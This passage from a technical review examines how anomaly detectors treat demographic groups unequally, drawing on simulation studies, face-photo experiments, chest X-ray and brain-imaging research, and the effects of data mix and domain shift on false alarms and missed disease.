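Extra noise in B's features did little harm when the true cases were clustered. For this test, though, Ding and colleagues moved the cluster from 3 to 10 on the incriminating features so that it would stay distinct despite the noise. Because the cluster was easy to find and the number of flags was fixed, few flags were left for normal people with extreme values.

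The results were very different when the true cases were scattered. Noise pushed normal members of group B to the edge of the distribution, where the true cases also lay, and the detectors confused the two. They raised more false alarms in group B, caught fewer of its true cases and had lower precision for the group. Overall accuracy fell for all four detectors. The harm from bad measurement therefore depends partly on how wrongdoers behave, which an agency may not know in advance.

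Ding and colleagues also simulated systematic over-counting, such as inflated arrest counts, by adding up to 8 to every incriminating feature in group B. The shift had no noticeable effect on the detectors as long as the groups were far enough apart on the proxies. A detector that treats B as a separate cluster compares its members mostly with one another, and the shift moves them all together. This gives little reassurance about real systems, because when a detector measures everyone's distance from a shared centre, as in the earlier calculation, a shift of one standard deviation raises the share of B flagged from 5% to 17%.

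### Disguised membership

In the last experiment, some members of B gave false answers on a random selection of the proxy features, as people who fear discrimination might. These members then resembled A on some features and B on others, which split B into small subgroups.

Local outlier factor flagged more and more of these pockets until, past a certain level, it flagged nobody in A, not even the fraudsters. The third proposition uses the same formula, but m is now the size of a pocket of normal people. Five proxies can be altered in 31 combinations, so 400 people spread evenly over them would form pockets of about 13. With k at 240 and Δ three times d, a normal person in such a pocket scores 2.9 and a fraudster in A's cluster of 100 scores 2.2, so the normal people in the pockets fill the list before the detector reaches A's fraudsters.

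Isolation forest performed better because it cuts on one feature at a time. The pockets exist only in the proxy features, so a cut on an incriminating feature can still separate the true cases. If each of the 15 features is equally likely to be picked, the chance that four consecutive cuts all use proxies is (1/3)⁴, or about 1%. With ten proxies among 20 features, the chance would be about 6%, but Ding and colleagues did not vary the proportions.

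The autoencoder did badly because a more varied group is harder to compress. FairOD also failed. It kept the two groups' flag rates and true positive rates fairly close, but group B still had more false alarms and lower precision, so a check for statistical parity alone would have missed most of the problem.

### Whether the data or the detector is the cause

Ding and colleagues argue that biased data does not fully explain biased algorithms, although engineers often blame the data. Each injected bias produces a property that a group can also have naturally. Incomes may be more spread out in one group than in another, and biomarkers can vary with age, sex or race. "Asian" and "Hispanic" each cover many distinct populations, which may form separate clusters much as the disguised members did. The paper also cites a 2011 dispute in which companies including Google and Facebook tried to block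 users whose unusual names they presumed to be fake. African first names vary a great deal, so such a rule could exclude people whose names were recorded correctly.

Hooker's *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* makes a related argument about machine learning in general. Real data are messy, and designers cannot foresee every feature that will cause problems. Their own choices, such as how long to train a model or whether to add privacy protections, can also change its accuracy for groups with few examples in the data.

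The best practical evidence for the view that bias comes from the data is in face analysis. After the researcher Joy Buolamwini exposed failures on darker faces, companies could retrain their models on a wider range of people, and IBM built a new data set partly from Bollywood films. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that models trained on better data gave better results on darker faces. The simulations also offer some support, because changing the data was enough to create the gaps. Before the injection, the groups differed only in their position on the proxies, so the detectors had no basis for favouring either.

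But on the same thinned population, switching from isolation forest to local outlier factor shifted the harm from group B to group A. Since the data were identical, they cannot alone explain the reversal. Disparities in real photographs also varied with both the data and the detector. Livanos and Davidson ran an autoencoder and a deep one-class network on two collections of faces and found an average ratio of flag rates of 1.4 on one and 1.13 on the other. Within the first collection, the ratio for people with beards was above 3 with the autoencoder and below 1.3 with the deep one-class network.

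The success with faces also transfers poorly to anomaly detection. The face models were trained on correct answers, and more examples of darker faces helped them learn those answers, whereas an anomaly detector learns what is common. If B is small because of poor sampling, collecting more of its members corrects an error. If B really is a tenth of the population, balancing the training set will usually lower its scores too. But the designer is then deciding that the detector's definition of normal should not depend on a group's actual size, which may well be the right decision.

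Ding and colleagues are right that bias is not merely a data problem, but they have not shown that the detector matters more than the data, and they found no detector that is safe under every bias. Choosing the least harmful one requires knowing which bias the data contain, and they used simulated data because that is unknown for real data sets. The comparison also leaves out what people do with the scores. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is* (2021) locates bias in data, models and the context of use, and describes Kentucky judges who more often overrode recommendations to grant bail when the defendant was Black than when the defendant was white.

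### Unequal base rates as a justification

The paper's most contentious suggestion is that some groups may naturally be more inclined to certain crimes, such as internet crime and human trafficking. The published version says that if there is evidence of this, "it may be appropriate to penalize different groups at varying rates". It gives no such evidence for any particular group.

The suggestion has two readings. If B truly contains twice the share of fraudsters, a perfect detector will flag members of B at twice the rate, and few would object because each flag will be based on what that person did. But an agency could also take the base rate as a reason to treat every member of B with more suspicion. That would violate the paper's definition of fairness, under which flags may depend only on the incriminating features.

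The experiments don't support explaining unequal flagging by differences in base rates either. When group B had fewer true cases than group A, all four detectors flagged B at a rate above its base rate. Ding and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test with base rates that differed from the start, keeping the total number of true cases fixed. A difference in flag rates therefore cannot be assumed to reflect a difference in conduct.

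Outside a simulation, true base rates are rarely known, and they are often estimated from arrest counts, which the paper describes as distorted. Suppose 5% of each group commits fraud, but investigators discover 40% of the cases in group A and 80% of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 2% and 4%. A detector that flags B twice as often as A would score 1 on the paper's measure of amplification and so pass, even though both groups commit fraud at the same rate.

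An agency could get better estimates by investigating people chosen at random, regardless of their scores. It would need to investigate about 430 people in each group, most of them innocent, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true base rates of 5% and 10% at the 5% significance level.

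## Experiments on face photographs and chest X-rays

Livanos and Davidson ran detectors on face photographs as they were and compared the results across groups. In *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024) changed one thing about a training set of chest X-rays and compared how each group's results changed. The two studies seem to disagree about group size, which ranked last among four possible causes in the face study but predicted performance almost perfectly in the X-ray study.

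### Unequal flagging among famous faces

Livanos and Davidson used 50,000 photographs from CelebA, which mostly shows people in film, television and music, and about 13,000 from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which also includes politicians, sports stars and criminals. Tags such as "Male", "Chubby" or "Wearing Hat" describe each picture. Each of the 111 tags across the two collections divides its collection into people who have the tag and people who don't. They ran an autoencoder and a deep one-class network on both collections, which gave 222 results, one for each tag and model. Each result is the median of five training runs.

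Each result is the larger flag rate divided by the smaller, so 1 means both groups were flagged at the same rate. These photographs show no illness or misconduct to detect, so the study has no true positive rates or precision to report.

Over 70% of the 222 ratios were below 1.2. The larger ones mostly depended on the combination of detector and collection. The high ratio for beards mentioned earlier, for example, appeared only with the autoencoder on CelebA. Ratios for the tags closest to protected attributes were also inconsistent. CelebA has no tags for race, and the two collections define their age tags differently.

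| Tag | CelebA, autoencoder | CelebA, one-class | LFW, autoencoder | LFW, one-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Young | 2.00 | 1.09 | – | – |
| Senior | – | – | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| Black | – | – | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Asian | – | – | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| White | – | – | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The autoencoder showed a large disparity between age groups and the one-class network showed very little, but the one-class network had the larger gap for Black and Asian people. An organisation that switched detectors to fix an age disparity could end up with a racial one.

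Livanos and Davidson report that fewer than 2% of groups were treated unfairly every time, and they give tags for body weight and hats as examples. Even that figure looks too high given the results in their appendix. The ratios for "Chubby" are 2.99 and 1.16 on CelebA and 1.09 and 1.38 on LFW, so two of the four are below 1.2, which the paper counts as fair.

Since the ratios don't show whether a group is flagged more or less often, they can also hide gaps. The one-class network has a ratio of 1.00 for white people, but 1.35 for Black people and 1.23 for Asian people. This could happen if the network flags one of the smaller groups more often than average and another less often, so that the two cancel out when everyone who isn't white is counted as a single group.

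Chance also inflates the ratios. If a detector flagged 5% of LFW regardless of race, it should flag 28 of the roughly 560 photographs tagged "Black", but the number would typically be off by about 5 in either direction. That variation would push the ratio to 1.2 or higher roughly 30% of the time. Taking the median of five training runs doesn't help, because all five use the same people. Some of the 222 ratios will therefore look bad by chance.

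Research on video shows how much correcting for the number of comparisons can matter. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) tested models that name the action in a clip, rather than anomaly detectors, by changing the skin colour of the person shown. Switching between several pairs of skin colours seemed to change predictions significantly more often than switching between others. Nearly all of these differences were no longer significant after the correction, although the researchers add that their footage may have been too unrealistic to reveal a bias.

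Chance cannot plausibly explain the largest ratios for faces. Hats appear in about 5% of CelebA's photographs, or roughly 2,400 of them. The ratio for hats was 1.6 with the autoencoder and 5.0 with the one-class network. Wearing a hat is no reason to investigate someone, but Livanos and Davidson point out that men often wear hats in photographs. A detector that reacts to hats can therefore flag more men without having learned anything about sex.

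### Four proposed causes

Livanos and Davidson proposed four reasons why a group might be flagged more, and measured how strongly each one correlated with the flag-rate ratio across tags. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The table gives one correlation for each detector.

| Proposed cause | Measure | Correlation with the ratio |
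|---|---|---|
| Hard to compress | Reconstruction error on one side of the tag divided by error on the other | 0.57 and 0.52 |
| Irrelevant features | Share of the reconstruction error that lies outside the face | 0.34 and 0.47 |
| Wrong tags | Rate at which people got the tag by mistake or missed it | 0.26 and 0.33 |
| Group size | Share of the collection on the larger side of the tag | 0.22 and 0.25 |

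Group size had the weakest correlation of the four, at 0.25, which means that a straight line accounts for about 6% of the variation in the ratios. This was unexpected because Davidson and Zhang had blamed under-representation for the flagging of Black people and men in an earlier study. Individual tags show why the correlation is so low. Bald people make up 2.3% of CelebA, but the autoencoder's ratio for them was only 1.16. The tag "High Cheekbones" splits the collection almost in half, yet its ratio was 1.55.

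The top correlation is partly a result of how incompressibility is measured. An autoencoder's anomaly score is its reconstruction error, so the measure of incompressibility is the ratio of the two groups' average scores. The correlation is not much higher, probably because a flag depends on the highest scores in a group, which the average describes poorly. On CelebA, "Chubby" and "Mustache" had similar ratios of average error, 1.23 and 1.30, but their flag-rate ratios were 2.99 and 1.28.

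Livanos and Davidson expected small size, irrelevant features and wrong tags to make a group hard to compress, and poor compression to lead to unequal flagging, but the data did not fit this. In their final model, all four properties connect directly to unfairness, and properties also connect to one another wherever their correlation is at least 0.15. Livanos and Davidson call this a hierarchy, but correlations cannot show which property causes which, and the study did not test this by changing the properties, for example by enlarging a group or removing hats.

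The evidence that the four causes together explain unfairness is also weaker than it looks. For each tag, the combined model uses whichever of the four trend lines comes closest to the observed ratio, and with four lines to choose from, one will usually be close. To address this objection, Livanos and Davidson generated 10,000 sets of random data with the same individual correlations. The random sets almost never fitted as well as the real data, which is decent evidence that the causes complement each other. But the model can't predict how a detector will treat a group it has not yet scored, because choosing a line requires the observed ratio.

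### An experiment that changed the training set

Meissen and colleagues could draw stronger conclusions about cause because they controlled who was in the training data. They used three large public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, and CheXpert from Stanford Hospital. ChestX-ray14, the smallest, has 112,120 images, of which Meissen and colleagues count 60,361 as normal.

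The researchers trained the detectors only on normal images. For each comparison, they built training sets of equal size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100%. For sex, one set contained only women, another 90% women and 10% men, and so on to a set of only men. They tested every detector on a set that was half male and half female, with equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients. They did the same for age, comparing patients aged 31 or younger with those aged 61 or older, and for race, comparing Black and white patients in MIMIC-CXR. CheXpert also records race, but using it would have left only about 500 training images.

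The main detector was an autoencoder that reconstructs features extracted by another network instead of pixels. A second detector, reverse distillation, served as a check and gave the same pattern. Each setting had ten training runs, for a total of 1,560 trained models.

Each group had equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, so unequal base rates cannot explain the gaps. But the labels come from software that read the radiologists' reports, and such software makes many mistakes, particularly for the oldest patients. If the software marked a diseased patient as healthy and the detector flagged that patient, the study counted a correct flag as a false alarm.

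### Subgroup-AUROC

Meissen and colleagues report a "score" for each group, where a higher score means better detection, not a higher anomaly score. The score is a variant of a common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random scoring.

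Researchers usually compare groups by calculating a separate AUROC for each. Meissen and colleagues argue that this misses the problem they were looking for. For example, if every patient in group B scored exactly 20 points higher than a matching patient in group A, the two AUROCs would be identical, but a single threshold for both groups could still flag more of group B.

| | Healthy patients | Diseased patients |
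|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10, 20, 30 | 25, 35, 45 |
| Group B | 30, 40, 50 | 45, 55, 65 |

Within A, the diseased patient has the higher score in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. It is also 0.89 within B, since adding 20 to every score leaves the order unchanged. The detector performs equally well on both groups by this measure, but a hospital uses one threshold for everybody. If it flags all scores above 35, it flags none of the three healthy patients in A and two of the three in B.

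Subgroup-AUROC brings the common threshold back in. For a group s, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a threshold.
2. Work out the true positive rate over all diseased patients, whatever their group.
3. Work out the false positive rate over the healthy members of s only.
4. Plot the two rates as one point, repeat for every threshold, and take the area under the resulting curve.

In symbols, with P for the whole population,

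sAUROC(s) = ∫₀¹ TPR_P(FPR_s⁻¹(x)) dx

The subgroup-AUROC for a group s is the probability that a random diseased patient from the whole population scores higher than a random healthy member of s. The example has six diseased patients in total and three healthy members of each group, which makes 18 pairs for each group. The diseased patient scores higher in 17 of the pairs for A and in 11 for B, so the subgroup-AUROCs are 0.94 and 0.61.

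The same pattern appeared in real images. On ChestX-ray14, a group's anomaly scores rose as its share of the training data fell, and its false positive rate also rose at a common threshold that caught 95% of diseased patients. The ordinary AUROC for each group did not follow this pattern. Adding men or older patients to the training set left AUROC unchanged or lowered it for all groups.

Subgroup-AUROC covers only one kind of harm, false alarms. At the threshold of 35 in the example, the detector catches all three diseased patients in group B but only one of the three in group A, even though A has a much better subgroup-AUROC. Meissen and colleagues chose to focus on false alarms because they expected under-represented groups to suffer from them most. A hospital that uses a detector to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first should be at least as concerned about missed disease.

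*Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning* (2024) had already used a measure of that harm, the "marginal AUC". This is the probability that a random diseased member of the group scores higher than a random healthy patient from any group. For groups A and B it gives 0.61 and 0.94, the same two numbers in reverse order. Reporting both measures would show whether a group is harder to diagnose or just scores higher overall.

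### The effect of a group's share

The detector did better on a group as that group's share of the training data grew, and the relation was nearly linear. The average correlation between share and subgroup-AUROC was 0.98 for sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. Meissen and colleagues could predict the result for any mixture by measuring only at 0% and 100% and drawing a line between them. The predictions were off by about 0.006 on average for sex and age, and by less than 0.005 for race.

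Going from a training set of only women to one of only men raised subgroup-AUROC by 0.050 for men and lowered it by 0.089 for women. Going from only young to only old patients raised it by 0.040 for old patients and lowered it by 0.074 for young patients. Women and young patients therefore lost more by being left out of the training data than men and old patients did. Subgroup-AUROC also changed more steeply with the training mixture for Black patients than for white patients, whose results depended only weakly on the mixture, with a correlation of 0.40.

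The straight line differs from the result of the earlier calculation with two groups lying far apart. There, the smaller group's anomaly score rose by the same amount each time its share halved, and would have grown without limit as the share approached zero. With the X-rays, cutting women from 10% of the training set to none reduced the detector's performance on them about as much as cutting them from 60% to 50%, and a detector trained only on men's X-rays still worked on women to some extent. This is probably because male and female chests are similar enough for a detector to learn much of what is normal in one from the other.

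### What balanced training left behind

Even when half the training images came from each sex, the detector did better on men in all three collections. The gap was large on ChestX-ray14, where the detector scored 0.71 for men and 0.60 for women. This means that a random diseased patient had a lower anomaly score than a random healthy man in 29% of pairs, and than a random healthy woman in 40%.

The gap was smallest when the training mixture was 70% women on CheXpert, 80% on MIMIC-CXR and 100% on ChestX-ray14. The slopes suggest that even training only on women did not close the gap on ChestX-ray14. The relation is linear and the slopes add up to 0.139 across the full range, so moving from half men to none should narrow the gap by about 0.07, from 0.11 to 0.04. This estimate is rough because the slopes are averages for all three collections.

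The results for age are harder to interpret. Under balanced training, the detector did better on older patients in two collections and better on younger ones in MIMIC-CXR, by 0.73 to 0.63. This reversal between hospitals suggests that the gap is not simply due to older chests being harder to model. It could come from differences in how ill the patients were or in how well the software labelled them, but the study cannot separate these explanations. The gap between the sexes can also reverse. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) found that detectors rated male brains as more anomalous than female ones.

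When trained on racially balanced data, the main detector showed no significant difference between Black and white patients. This is the study's most encouraging result, though it comes from one hospital and two racial groups.

*How do deep-learning models generalize across populations?* compared anomaly scores for African American and non-Hispanic white patients, with and without chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung condition. Training on matched, equal numbers from both groups produced fewer shifts in scores between the groups among patients with the same state of health. Of the three methods tested, cOOpD showed no obvious separation between the groups whatever the training mixture, while another showed clear shifts. Choosing the right detector seems to have reduced differences between the groups at least as much as balancing the data did.

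*Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compared two models that learned general features from eye photographs before training on a particular disease. One model learned from a cohort in which 28% of people were under 40 and 4% were over 70. In the other model's cohort, 1.5% were under 40 and 52% were over 70. For diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, the model from the younger cohort had an AUROC 0.073 higher than the other model on young patients and 0.047 lower on old ones. This pattern fits what Meissen and colleagues found, but the cohorts came from different sources and differed in more than age, so this was not a controlled experiment.

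### Groups that combine sex and age

Meissen and colleagues also trained detectors on the normal images in MIMIC-CXR without adjusting the mix of patients, which is closer to what a hospital would do with its own archive. The detectors performed better on men than on women and better on young patients than on old ones. For old women, the combined disadvantage was larger than the sum of the two separate ones.

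| Comparison | Gap in subgroup-AUROC |
|---|---|
| Young men over young women | 0.042 |
| Old men over old women | 0.085 |
| Young men over old men | 0.068 |
| Young women over old women | 0.112 |

If the effects of sex and age were independent, performance would be 0.042 + 0.068, or 0.11, lower for older women than for young men. The actual difference is about 0.15. Auditing sex and age separately would therefore reveal both gaps but underestimate the gap for older women. Performance was about equal for Black and white patients overall, but slightly worse for Black patients in the combined groups.

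These results are hard to explain by rarity alone. The average age in MIMIC-CXR is 60, so older patients are not a small minority, but the detector did worse on them than on patients aged 31 or younger.

Separate thresholds are also less practical when groups combine several attributes. Sex, age and race with two values each require eight thresholds, and every further attribute at least doubles that number and leaves fewer patients for estimating each threshold.

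### How much representation matters

The correlations of about 0.25 for faces and 0.98 for X-rays come from experiments that tested different things. Livanos and Davidson compared many groups that differ in size but also in hats, beards, lighting and much else. Meissen and colleagues took one group at a time and changed only its share of the training data. A correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so a modest effect can have a correlation near 1 when nothing else varies.

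Both results can hold in the same data. For example, across many groups, performance on each group might rise linearly by 0.07 as its share goes from 0% to 100%. The groups might also differ in how hard they are to model, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their shares might have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Differences in share would then produce a standard deviation in performance of only 0.0175, compared with 0.05 from differences in difficulty. The correlation between share and performance would be 0.33 across groups, although it would be exactly 1 within each group.

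Those numbers are invented, but the X-ray results are of similar size. The detector's performance on women was 0.089 lower when the training set contained no women than when it contained only women. With equal shares of men and women, the performance gap between them on ChestX-ray14 was 0.11. So a group's share of the training data has a predictable effect, but whatever makes one group harder to model than another can easily have a larger one. Collecting more images of a neglected group is worth doing, but a balanced training set is poor evidence that a detector treats people equally.

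The face study probably understates the effect of group size. It measures size by the larger of the two groups under each tag and unfairness by the higher of their two flag rates, so it cannot distinguish a detector that flags a minority too often from one that flags the majority too often. If both happen, the effect of being in the minority will look weaker than it is.

### Supervised models on the same X-rays

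Supervised models offer a useful comparison because they learn from diseased images as well as normal ones. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 of them on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each model combined one of nine networks that turn an X-ray into a list of features with a simple classifier for one of 13 findings, such as pneumonia. Each model used one threshold for everyone, set to catch 80% of the positive images in a validation set.

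None of the 117 models showed a significant difference in ordinary AUROC between racial groups within either hospital. The false positive rate differed significantly between groups in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford. In Boston, the median model gave 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in the group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. At Stanford, the difference was 6. Groups A and B in the example above show the same pattern: cases are ranked equally well within each group, but a shared threshold produces unequal error rates.

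The models missed more disease in the groups where they raised fewer false alarms. Among Boston patients under 40, they typically raised false alarms on 13 of 100 X-rays without the finding for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28 of 100 for white patients. They caught 50 of 100 true findings in the Hispanic or Latino group and 70 of 100 in the white group. Comparing false alarms alone would therefore make the models appear to favour Hispanic or Latino patients.

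White patients, the largest group in Boston, had the highest false positive rate in 75 of the 117 models. An anomaly detector that penalised rarity should have wrongly flagged smaller groups more often. The result fits the earlier point that a supervised model does not score people by how common they are, so its error rate need not be highest for the smallest group.

Lotfinia and colleagues also trained feature networks on a racially balanced set of X-rays. The median gap in false positive rates within hospitals was 0.096, compared with 0.089 for networks trained on the natural mixture and 0.093 for an untrained network with random settings. Balancing the data at this stage did not reduce the gap. This result applies only to the feature networks, because the later classifiers and thresholds still used the natural mixture.

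The absence of significant differences in AUROC does not rule out moderate differences in ranking. In Boston, a gap typically had to reach about 0.08 to be significant even before the correction for multiple tests, and the median observed gap was 0.06.

Lotfinia and colleagues checked more carefully than most researchers whether their results could be due to chance. Several X-rays of one patient resemble each other, so 1,000 images from 200 people carry less information than 1,000 images from 1,000 people. When the researchers shuffled the race labels among patients, so that no real difference could exist, they still found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time with a test that treated every image as independent, compared with 5% of the time with a test that resampled whole patients. Meissen and colleagues based their comparisons under balanced training on ten training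 runs, which mainly measure how much a result varies when the same detector is retrained and provide less evidence about whether the gap would recur with other patients.

Across the pooled test patients from both hospitals, 40 of the 117 models showed a significant racial difference in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic or Latino patients came from Boston and most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so part of the apparent difference between races was a difference between hospitals.

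## When the people judged differ from the people the detector learned from

Moving a detector from one place to another can create a new gap between groups. The *source domain* is the population and conditions the detector learned from, and the *target domain* is the population and conditions in which an organisation uses it. Any difference between them is a *domain shift*.

### What can change between the two

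The simplest difference is in the mix of groups. A hospital may buy a detector that learned mostly from patients in their thirties and use it on a ward of seventy-year-olds. A group's features can also differ between datasets, even when its label is the same. Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024), in *To which reference class do you belong?*, point out that the Asian volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, are mostly of South Asian origin, while those in the American Human Connectome Project are probably mostly East Asian. New measuring equipment changes the recorded values even if the people stay the same. The base rate can also change, for example when a disease spreads in one group but not in another.

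The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) calls a change in the mix of groups "demographic shift", a change in features "covariate shift" and a change in base rate "label shift". In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022), An, Ding and colleagues instead distinguish shifts that only alter proportions from shifts that introduce something new, such as a scanner absent from the training data. New conditions are harder to handle because nothing in the source domain shows how a model will behave under them.

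If the detector and its threshold stay fixed, a change in group mix alone does not change any group's error rates. It can change them only if the organisation retrains the detector on the new population, or flags a fixed number of people and so lets the threshold move.

A change in base rates has a subtler effect, which Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out for classifiers. They assume that normal people and true cases in each group look the same as before and only their proportions change. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, because each describes only one of those two sets of people. The flag rate depends on both:

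flag rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 5%, and a detector catches 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 3% of normal people in each. It flags 5.9% of each group, and about half the flags are correct. If group B's base rate rises to 15% in the target domain, the detector flags 11.6% of B, and 78% of those flags are correct. The detector no longer has statistical parity or equal precision, although it still wrongly flags 3% of normal people in each group. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can keep parity when base rates change only if the two rates move in a particular proportion. In this example, they would have to move by the same number of percentage points.

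The argument about true and false positive rates requires only a fixed score, so it also applies to anomaly detectors. It fails once the features of normal people change.

### A threshold that no longer fits one group

A detector might use a single measurement, such as the thickness of some tissue. In the source hospital, normal members of both groups average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The detector flags anyone more than 19.6 away from 100, which includes 5% of normal people in each group. The disease lowers the measurement by 30 on average, so the detector catches 85% of cases.

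In the target hospital, group A is unchanged, but everyone in group B, healthy or ill, measures 6 higher.

| In the target hospital | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of normal members | 100 | 106 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| True positive rate | 85% | 67% |

More of group B's healthy members cross the upper limit and are wrongly flagged, and more of its ill members stay above the lower limit and are missed. If B's values had moved down by 6 instead, the false positive rate would still be 9.2%, but the detector would catch 95% of B's ill members.

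The hospital could easily miss this because, if B makes up a fifth of its patients, the overall false positive rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.8%. Resetting the threshold to bring the overall rate back to 5% would still leave false positive rates of 4.2% in A and 8.1% in B.

### Brain norms applied to other populations

Researchers now build charts for the brain that work much like growth charts for children. A normative model predicts a measurement, such as the thickness of the cortex in one region, from a person's age and sex. The person's deviation score is how many standard deviations the actual value is from the prediction. Adding a threshold for this score makes the model a simple anomaly detector.

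Rutherford and colleagues tested a widely used set of such models, trained on about 58,000 people. Nobody knows their racial mix, because many of the original studies did not record or share it. The models overestimated cortical thickness for Black and Asian people across most of the brain, while the average deviation for white people was close to zero. Among the 533 Americans tested, scores differed significantly between white and Black people in 55% of brain regions, and between white and Asian people in 40%.

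Yet the share of people with extreme deviations (more than two standard deviations) looked similar across the American groups. In the British data, Asian participants had more of these deviations. A difference in averages does not always produce many extra flags. In the worked example, a shift of 2 instead of 6 would raise B's false positive rate only from 5.0% to 5.5%.

Rutherford and colleagues then trained new models, with and without race as an input, on samples that were at least 93% white. Including race cut the share of regions with a white–Black difference from 51% to 5% in the American data. In the British data, the share with a white–Asian difference fell only from 25% to 19%. About 60 of the 29,553 people in the British training set were Asian, so the model had very little data from which to learn an adjustment. Even with race included, another model could predict a person's race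 from the full set of deviation scores, with an average AUROC of 0.85 in the American data.

*Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error, missed disease. The team built one set of norms from 43,037 people in China and another from 56,339 in Western countries, and applied both to Chinese patients. In 399 people with Alzheimer's disease, the Western norms flagged fewer extreme deviations than the Chinese norms, with a Cohen's d of 0.58 (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation). Of 296 brain measures, the Western norms significantly undercounted extreme deviations in 82 and overcounted them in 28, even though the team had added 1,223 healthy Chinese people to the Western training data for this comparison. The differences were much smaller for schizophrenia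 (0.14) and depression (0.06).

A higher count of extreme deviations in patients is an improvement only if the count doesn't also rise in healthy people, and Sun and colleagues compared counts only in patients. However, they showed that the Chinese norms better predicted the measurements of 1,368 healthy Chinese people. This makes real disease the likelier explanation for the extra deviations, at least in Alzheimer's disease, where most of them matched the known pattern of shrinkage.

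The problem is older than machine learning. *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, a review, cites a study that applied North American norms for cognitive tests to groups from Morocco, Spain and Colombia. The norms wrongly indicated impairment 20% of the time.

### Brain scanners and healthy brains

In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers report the largest test of anomaly detectors under such conditions. They trained detectors on two types of magnetic resonance image, using 2,976 T1 scans and 2,972 T2 scans. All the scans came from healthy people aged 6 to 89 and were taken on six scanners. The text refers to six detectors, but the results cover eight.

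Four of the detectors (RIAD, IterMask, ANDi and Disyre) use image reconstruction error. The other four compare features from a network trained on everyday photographs. Each detector scores every voxel, a three-dimensional pixel. Frotscher and colleagues chose the threshold for each detector that gave the best Dice score on 92 scans with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter damage. The Dice score measures the overlap between the flagged area and the lesion as marked by an expert, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

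The table gives Dice scores for strokes on familiar and new scanners, and false positive rates for healthy men and women in a separate study of ageing. All figures are for T1 images.

| Detector | Dice, familiar scanners | Dice, new scanners | False positives, men | False positives, women | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIAD | 0.08 | 0.10 | 14.1% | 12.5% | 0.58 |
| IterMask | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.49% | 0.33% | 0.21 |
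| ANDi | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.22 |
| Disyre | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.14% | 0.10% | 0.13 |
| FAE | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1.05% | 0.60% | 0.77 |
| UniAD | 0.18 | 0.18 | 4.95% | 3.16% | 0.54 |
| Reverse distillation | 0.12 | 0.13 | 2.20% | 1.24% | 0.45 |
| PatchCore | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.10 |

These false positive rates are shares of healthy voxels, not of healthy people. They show that the detectors mark more of a healthy man's brain as abnormal, but they don't measure how many more men a hospital would call back.

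**Sex and age.** Every detector had a higher false positive rate for men on both image types. The difference was usually smaller on T2 images, where Cohen's d ranged from 0.09 to 0.37. False positives also rose significantly with age for every detector, though the text does not give the strength of the correlation. Lesion detection was much less sensitive to age, and among patients with brain tumours, only UniAD's Dice scores fell significantly as age rose. Older people therefore faced more false alarms but, judging by the tumour results, no higher chance of a missed lesion.

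Frotscher and colleagues attribute the age effect to normal changes in the ageing brain. The mix of ages in the training data may also have contributed. About 58% of the training scans came from two cohorts, one of young adults and one of children and adolescents, so older brains were probably rarer in training than in the ageing study. The researchers didn't vary the age mix, so we can't tell how much each factor contributed.

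Frotscher and colleagues report that the most accurate detectors were among the least biased. This holds for Disyre and ANDi, which ranked first and second overall and had fairly small values of d. But FAE, which ranked third, was the best at detecting tumours on T1 images and also had the largest sex gap on them. A hospital choosing a detector for that task by accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the largest gap.

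The finding also depends on how one measures bias. RIAD, one of the weakest detectors, has a large d, but its false-positive rate for men is only 1.13 times its rate for women. PatchCore has the smallest d because its false positives vary so much from person to person that the difference between the sexes looks small by comparison, but its ratio is 1.5. Disyre's ratio is 1.4. Accurate detectors make fewer false alarms overall, which leaves less room for a gap in absolute terms, but those false alarms are not split more evenly between men and women.

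The researchers sorted stroke scans into four bands by lesion size so that they could compare scanners fairly. Disyre, ANDi and, less clearly, IterMask lost accuracy on new scanners when the lesions were large. The detectors that compare features mostly kept their accuracy, except for FAE, perhaps because it compares its features as if they were images and so picks up differences between scanners. Disyre was still by far the best detector on new scanners. Lesion size affected every detector more than the scanner did.

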